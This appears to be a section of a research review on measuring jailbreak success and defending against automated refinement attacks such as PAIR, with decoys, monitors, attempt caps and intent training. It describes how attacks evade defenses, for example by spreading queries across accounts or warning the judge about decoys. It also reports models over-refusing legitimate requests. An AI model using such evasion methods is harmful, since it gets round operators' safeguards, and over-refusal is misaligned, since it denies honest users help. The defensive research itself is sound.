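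The human labels have limits too, because the labelers were members of the research team and often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.46 to 0.57 for nudity and only 0.24 to 0.38 for violence, self-injury, suicide and hate.

A weak judge does more harm when a method also trains its attacker model on the judge's scores, because the attacker can learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly accepts. Kharlapenko and colleagues ran one such method, Curiosity-driven red teaming, and it succeeded 100% of the time according to its own detector. When they scored the same images with Gemini, the success rate was zero.

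### Correcting a measured rate

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*:

α ≈ (measured rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

For the two models in Chouldechova and colleagues' example, correcting for scoring errors gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5 and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5, which is correct for both. The error rates have to come from a sample that people have labeled. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the tester needed about 200 labeled replies to get an uncertainty interval less than 10 points wide.

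Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that labelling replies from one model and reusing the error rates for others can make a comparison worse. In the example above, applying the first model's error rates to the second gives (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 73%, which widens a false gap from 14 points to 23. In Fiedler's test on biology exam questions, a shared correction put the weaker model ahead with apparent confidence. The risk is greatest when the judge can barely tell successes from failures, because the denominator is then close to zero and magnifies any mismatch in error rates.

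Having people label a sample from every condition in the comparison is safer. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) reports such a check on 250 replies from four versions of an image attack. Human labels would have shifted the four success rates by between −3.4 and +7.2 percentage points, without changing any of the paper's main rankings. But shifts in opposite directions can change the gap between two conditions by more than 10 points, so judge error alone could have produced a smaller gap.

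These corrections apply to tests with one reply per objective. In a loop, the accepted reply is the one that got past the judge after a search, so a false-positive rate measured on ordinary replies doesn't apply to it.

### What a clean result can prove

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much finding no successes should change beliefs about a model's risk, assuming a perfect judge. The measure is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the result if the model is risky divided by its probability if the model is acceptably safe. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way. The evidential ceiling of a test is the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds within a fixed testing budget.

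Suppose a model gives no harmful replies in a test with 520 prompts, the size of a popular public set of harmful requests. This result is only weak evidence about whether the model gives a harmful reply to one prompt in 1,000 or one in 2,000. The chance of seeing no harmful replies is 59% at the higher rate and 77% at the lower, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.77. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely would now put the higher one at 44% instead of 50%.

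A test of 520 prompts is much better at ruling out common failures than rare ones. If failure rates of one in 100 and one in 200 start out equally likely, a test with no failures has a likelihood ratio of 0.07 and lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 7%. To shift the odds tenfold between one in 10,000 and one in 20,000, a tester would need about 46,000 prompts. These numbers assume that the prompts are independent, but real test sets contain many variations on the same templates. Kaur calculates that moderate similarity within groups of 25 prompts would make 520 prompts worth only about 150 independent ones.

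Refinement can provide stronger evidence with far fewer runs if it succeeds much more often against risky models than against safe ones. The table shows how much a tester learns from one failed run in each of three cases. One bit of evidence shifts the odds by a factor of two.

| Chance of success against a risky model | Chance of success against a safe model | Evidence from one failed run |
|---|---|---|
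| 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.17 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.58 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | none |

In the first row, failure is nine times as likely against a safe model as against a risky one. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean replies to provide as much evidence about a harm rate of one in 1,000. In the last row, the procedure succeeds equally often against both models, so neither result helps tell them apart. Kaur chose these rates as illustrations and did not measure them. An attack success rate against a risky model gives only the first column, so it can't show which row applies.

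To fill in both columns, a tester has to run the whole procedure on models that they already know to be vulnerable or resistant. The museum could set up one copy of the assistant with a loosely worded rule that it knows will let prices leak, and another that has held up under long testing. It could also include photographs with the tags covered. The assistant can't read those prices, so almost every success recorded on them would be a judge error.

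If each prompt depends on the last reply, Kaur counts the whole run as one trial, however many prompts it contains. Ninety refined prompts about the vase that all fail count as one failed trial, and a second trial means starting over with a different tester or random seed. A failed run is also weaker evidence if the model behaves more carefully when it detects a test.

### What one success establishes

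A real success shows that the model can produce the output. Kaur calculates that if a procedure reports a false success with probability ε, a reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model has this ability by 1/ε, or by 100 when ε is 1%.

ε has to be the false-positive rate of the whole procedure. For a loop with 90 tries and a judge that wrongly accepts 1% of replies, ε is about 60%, so a recorded success raises the odds by a factor of less than 2. If a person then reads the reply, compares the price with the tag and gets the same answer in a new chat, ε drops to nearly zero.

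Chouldechova and colleagues describe this kind of red teaming as an "existence proof." At the museum, it would show that this version of the assistant, with this system prompt and these settings, can reveal the price of the vase in response to this prompt. That may be all the museum needs to know before rewriting its rule. But the result wouldn't show how often the assistant reveals prices, how much work an attacker would need to do, or whether another assistant would be safer.

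If a tester refines prompts by hand without logging how many tries they made and how many items they gave up on, the success rate can't be calculated. Chouldechova and colleagues note that such problems are often impossible to correct later unless researchers logged the experiment in great detail. They had to run new experiments for their own paper because the existing logs were not enough.

Official reports can also omit the counts needed to calculate a success rate per reply. Kaur gives the example of the Claude 2 model card, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts led to a reply more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five replies to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful.

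A tester without a log can still measure how reliably the final prompt works. If they send it 50 more times and the assistant gives the price in 30 of the replies, the prompt has a success rate of about 60% on that item. The first success shouldn't count, because it is the reason the tester chose the prompt. The 60% applies to one prompt found through an unrecorded search, so it can't show how often refinement by hand would succeed on the next item.

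## How defenders limit the feedback

A refinement loop depends on the target's replies, so an operator can slow it without making the model better at recognizing forbidden requests. The museum could shorten the assistant's refusals, watch for visitors who keep asking the same thing, cap the number of questions, or give useless answers to suspicious ones. It could also retrain the model to work out what a visitor wants before answering. Any of these measures can affect visitors who mean no harm.

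### Saying less

The simplest measure is to answer every forbidden request with the same short refusal. If the assistant always replies "I can't help with that" to questions about prices, its replies no longer show the tester that it can see the tag. Hiding the model's written reasoning and token probabilities removes the more detailed feedback that shortened the attacks in Kaneko and Baldwin's tests.

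A uniform refusal still shows the attacker that the attempt failed. Soosahabi and Namsani (2026), in *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems*, calculate what this means for a filter that blocks forbidden replies. Let *m* be the share of forbidden replies that the filter misses, and *b* the share of real successes that the attacker's judge overlooks. If every prompt would work without the filter and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one recognized success in *N* tries is

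1 − (1 − *m*(1 − *b*))^*N*

With a filter that misses 5% and a perfect judge, the attacker succeeds 40% of the time within 10 tries and 99% within 100.

This is again the formula for repeated tries. Its attacker discards refusals, so the result shows that blocking can't stop repetition, but it doesn't show that refusals help anyone write better prompts. The result is also a deliberate worst case. In the researchers' own tests, PAIR got a harmful answer past the filter Llama Guard 3 on only 5 of 50 requests in up to 50 steps, even when the model behind the filter had its own refusals removed.

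Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* that attackers learn from refusals. They ran PAIR against a filter that refused malicious requests and reported cumulative success rates of 12%, 26%, 36%, 80% and 100% over five steps. The table covers only successful attacks, so the final figure has to be 100%. But 44% of the successes came at the fourth step and only 12% at the first. If later prompts were no better than earlier ones, successes should have been most common at the start. The attacker model therefore seems to have improved its prompts, although the researchers didn't compare them with fresh ones.

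### Noticing a run of related requests

Rewrites of one request tend to resemble each other, so a service can convert each message into a list of numbers that represents its content, compare it with earlier messages from the same account, and flag accounts that send many similar ones. Researchers developed this method to protect image classifiers. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that similar harmless inputs, such as stills from a security camera, can trigger a false alarm, and that an attacker can avoid detection by spreading queries across several accounts.

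A monitor can instead link related requests across accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes one designed for attacks that AI agents carry out in pieces. Over two months, six testers who knew how it worked made more than 100,000 attacks on successive versions, using 1,159 user IDs. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions, and it helped catch repeated jailbreak attempts. Its flagging rate did not rise as activity built up within one conversation, so it may be less useful against someone who keeps rewriting a request in the same chat.

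The testers also found that an attack could be split across neighboring groups of related requests, so the researchers made the monitor compare each request with several groups instead of one.

Some services can't link requests to accounts, so *TwinGate* (2026) evaluates each request against the history of all the service's traffic. Its dataset includes 603,842 unrelated background requests, because most real traffic is harmless and a defense has to let it through. Even a 0.1% false alarm rate would flag about 600 of those requests.

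### Limiting the number of tries

Limiting the number of tries directly lowers the attacker's chance of success. In the worst case above, where the filter misses 5% of attempts, an attacker has a 14% chance of getting through in three tries and a 99% chance in a hundred.

None of these studies tested a cap on attempts as a defense, but two of them suggest how strict one would have to be. Stopping Zhao and colleagues' attacks after three steps would have prevented 64 of the 100 successes. In the tests of Intent-FT described below, PAIR sent 15 prompts in parallel each round, and most of the other defenses failed in the first round, so a cap would have had to be well below 15 prompts to help them.

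Attackers can get around a cap on attempts by using more accounts, or by refining a prompt on another model and sending only the finished version. The cap would also lock out honest museum visitors who ask three times because their first two photographs were blurred.

### Returning decoys

An attack loop stops when its judge accepts a reply, so a defender can try to make the judge accept a useless one. Soosahabi and Namsani's method filters for harmful replies and replaces them with text that sounds cooperative and stays on topic but contains nothing usable. They tested it with three automated attacks. The table shows the results for PAIR against Vicuna on 50 requests. In the last two rows, the attacker's judge was told to expect decoys, and a claimed success had to pass the judge on at least two of three repeats.

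| Attacker | What the filter returned | Runs that claimed success | Real successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PAIR | Refusal | 8 | 5 |
| Standard PAIR | Decoy | 43 | 0 |
| PAIR warned about decoys | Refusal | 8 | 5 |
| PAIR warned about decoys | Decoy | 37 | 2 |

Even the warned judge mistook decoys for real successes 35 times. The decoys also shortened the standard version of the attack from an average of 45 steps to about 20. With only 50 requests, the difference between 5 and 2 real successes could be chance.

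Decoys mainly slow down a patient attacker, because their protection weakens as the attacker checks more claimed successes by hand. Suppose the filter misses 5% of harmful replies and the attacker uses a panel of judges that accepts 71% of decoys. By the researchers' formula, checking one claimed success has at most a 6.7% chance of finding a real one, and checking five has at most a 29% chance. A stricter panel that accepts only 8% of decoys also rejects 18% of the real successes, but it raises these limits to 35% and 88%.

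Decoys are also useless when the output is easy to check. The museum's tester can compare any price the assistant gives with the tag, so a false price would not mislead the tester for long. Soosahabi and Namsani exclude such cases from their analysis.

Zhao and colleagues' method, ProAct, sends a decoy in place of a refusal. One model writes the decoy from a short summary of the request, and another checks whether it looks convincing. The researchers tested ProAct on six models with four attacks and four sets of requests. On one set of requests, PAIR's success rate fell from 57% to 3% against Qwen2.5 7B and from 58% to 1% against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over a conversation, still succeeded 52% of the time against Qwen, down from 100%. ProAct can't act until the model refuses, which may be why an attack that draws fewer refusals is harder to stop.

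Zhao and colleagues report that ProAct doesn't make the model less useful, because its scores on an instruction-following test stayed the same. But that test uses ordinary instructions, which models rarely refuse, so it would hardly ever have triggered a decoy. It therefore provides little evidence about users whose harmless questions the model wrongly refuses, and who would then get convincing but meaningless answers. Soosahabi and Namsani did not study the effect on honest users and accept that a chatbot may still need to give them clear refusals.

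### Training the model to state the intent first

The defenses so far leave the model unchanged. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2025) instead presents Intent-FT, a method that trains the model to begin every reply by stating what the user is trying to achieve. The training data includes 100 adversarial instructions, each paired with the plain harmful request behind it. For each pair, a larger model writes an explanation of how the instruction leads to that request, followed by a safe reply. The data also includes 500 harmless instructions with statements of intent and normal answers, so that the model learns to state the intent every time without treating that step as a sign of danger.

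Yeo and colleagues tested three models on 100 harmful requests and counted a reply as a success only if a judge model gave it the maximum harmfulness score of 10.

| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, up to 45 prompts per request | 88% → 19% | 99% → 22% | 98% → 40% |
| A fixed story template | 49% → 0% | 63% → 6% | 86% → 0% |
| A template with a computed ending | 90% → 7% | 99% → 49% | 63% → 0% |
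| Starting the model's answer for it | 41% → 3% | 56% → 3% | not run |
| Retraining on harmful examples | 71% → 0% | 70% → 0% | not run |

Intent-FT almost completely stopped the fixed template, but PAIR still succeeded on 19% to 40% of requests. Additional training on safe replies without the statement of intent didn't help against PAIR, which succeeded on 98% of requests against Llama. Prompting the models to analyze the intent, without training, lowered PAIR's rate to 32% on Llama but only to 89% on Qwen, so the training had an effect beyond that of the prompt.

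Two of the other results need caution. The computed ending normally relies on the probability of a particular first word. After Intent-FT, every reply starts with a statement of intent, so that signal no longer helps, and the researchers had the attack look for refusal phrases instead. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a weaker attack. In the retraining test, they mixed ten safe examples into the 100 harmful ones, which a company offering retraining as a service could do but an attacker retraining an open model wouldn't.

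The statement of intent could also give the tester feedback. If the museum's assistant wrote "The visitor wants the price on the tag" before refusing, the tester would know that it had understood the question. Hiding the statement would prevent this, but it would also keep honest visitors from noticing when the assistant had misunderstood them.

Intent-FT made Llama and GPT-4.1 mini refuse fewer of 250 harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as one about how to "smash" an exam, so it did not simply make the models refuse more. It also slightly lowered Llama's accuracy on three reasoning tests, by 1.6 to 4.8 percentage points.

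### What honest users lose

Honest users also reword their requests after a refusal, and they need to know why the assistant refused. Suppose a blind visitor asks the museum's assistant for the price of the vase because she can't read the tag. If the assistant explains that it isn't allowed to give prices and suggests asking at the desk, she can stop asking it. If the assistant only says "I can't help with that", she may reword the question several times, and a monitor that looks for related requests may flag her. However, the tester can also learn from the fuller explanation that the rule is the obstacle.

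Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OVERT*, measured how often image generators refuse harmless requests that look risky, such as a tutorial on using fireworks to destroy buildings in the video game Minecraft. They tested 1,800 such prompts in nine categories, along with 1,785 harmful ones.

| Service | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% |
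| DALL·E 3, developer interface | 18.5% | 57.2% |
| DALL·E 3, in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 3.0% |

The test included only prompts that an open model tended to refuse, so its refusal rates are much higher than ordinary users would see. The services tested are also no longer new. Safer models tended to refuse more harmless prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.898 (1 would mean the same order on both). But the trade-off isn't fixed, since DALL·E 3's developer interface refused about half as many harmless prompts as FLUX and slightly more of the harmful ones. Among prompts about illegal activities, DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT refused 74% of the harmless ones and only 67% of the harmful ones, so alarming words probably triggered some of its refusals.

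Goal drift also affects honest users, because rewriting a harmless request to get it accepted may change what it asks for. When a language model reworded the harmless prompts about illegal activities, ChatGPT's refusal rate fell from 74% to 3%, but the researchers judged that only 44% of the rewrites kept the original meaning.

Giving a good reason may not help either. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) wrote 1,290 requests for help getting around a rule. Most of the rules were unjust, absurd, imposed without authority or open to a justified exception, and a control group had sound rules. Across 18 configurations of seven model families, models did not give the requested help in 75.4% of replies about the questionable rules. When the request needed no dangerous knowledge, the figure was still 59.6%.

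The models responded to the reasons to some extent, helping with 24.6% of the questionable rules and 4.2% of the sound ones. More than half of the refusals considered whether the rule deserved to be followed, though that share is probably too high because the judge model found such reasoning in replies more often than human reviewers did. Being more willing to help is not enough on its own, since Grok 4 helped most often, in 58% of the questionable cases, but also helped in 33.5% of the control cases.

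Pattison and colleagues gave the reason in the first message and sent no follow-ups, so the study doesn't show whether explaining again would help. They also used no system prompts. An assistant with an operator's rule, like the museum's, might be even stricter.

### The same loop turned to protection

An operator can also run a refinement loop on its own service to make pictures safer. Jeon, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation*, trained a model that reads images to check each picture before the user receives it. The method works as follows:

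1. The image generator draws a picture from the user's prompt.
2. The checking model looks at the original prompt and the latest picture.
3. If the picture is safe and matches the request, the model keeps it. Otherwise it rewrites the prompt, and the generator draws again.
4. The process ends when the model keeps a picture or reaches its limit, which was three rewrites in the main tests.

These steps closely resemble those of FGPI, the attack on image generators described earlier, but have the opposite aim. The training reward combined a safety score for the picture, the picture's similarity to the original prompt and a bonus for keeping a picture that needed no change.

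The researchers tested the method on 300 prompts, 50 in each of six categories such as violence and harassment. Without protection, automatic detectors flagged 49% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4. An earlier method that rewrites the prompt without seeing the picture lowered this to 24%. The new method lowered it to 18% after one rewrite and 13% after three. One of the detectors had also supplied the safety score in training, so the checking model may have learned to miss some of the same unsafe pictures as that detector.

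Safer pictures matched the request slightly less well, with the similarity score falling from 0.233 after one rewrite to 0.212 after three. The checking model also changed many prompts that didn't need it. It kept only 8% of the first pictures, although the detectors had found nothing wrong with about half. A larger version kept 37% and had better similarity scores, but 16% of its final pictures were flagged. Each rewrite also means generating another picture.

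An attacker using this system would get a harmless picture, an off-target output, instead of a refusal. It is unknown whether this would slow refinement, because Jeon and colleagues tested a fixed set of prompts that nobody revised after seeing the safer pictures.

### Why fixed prompts are not enough

Suppose the museum blocks every message containing the word "price" and tests the filter on ten saved prompts that all use the word, so the success rate is zero. A tester running a refinement loop would see the first refusal and ask what the vase costs. The saved prompts could not reveal this weakness because they predate the filter, whereas the loop's second prompt is a response to it.

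A low success rate on fixed prompts therefore shows only that a defense stops those prompts, and perhaps similar ones. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google's account of its own work, criticizes many academic tests for the same reason, arguing that a capable attacker will adapt to the defense, so researchers need to attack with the defense in place to avoid overestimating its protection. The clearest example is the published defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke with adaptive attacks.

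Running an existing loop against a defense is a better test, but the loop may still be designed for an undefended model. Standard PAIR had no real successes against Soosahabi and Namsani's decoys, while a version with one added sentence in the judge's instructions and a repeat check had two. Those changes were modest, and an attacker with more time might find better ones. In a fair test, the tester would start the loop from scratch on the protected model with the same query budget as on the unprotected one, tell the attacker how the defense works, and have people check every claimed success. The tester should also send the protected model harmless requests that look suspicious and count how many get a refusal or a decoy.
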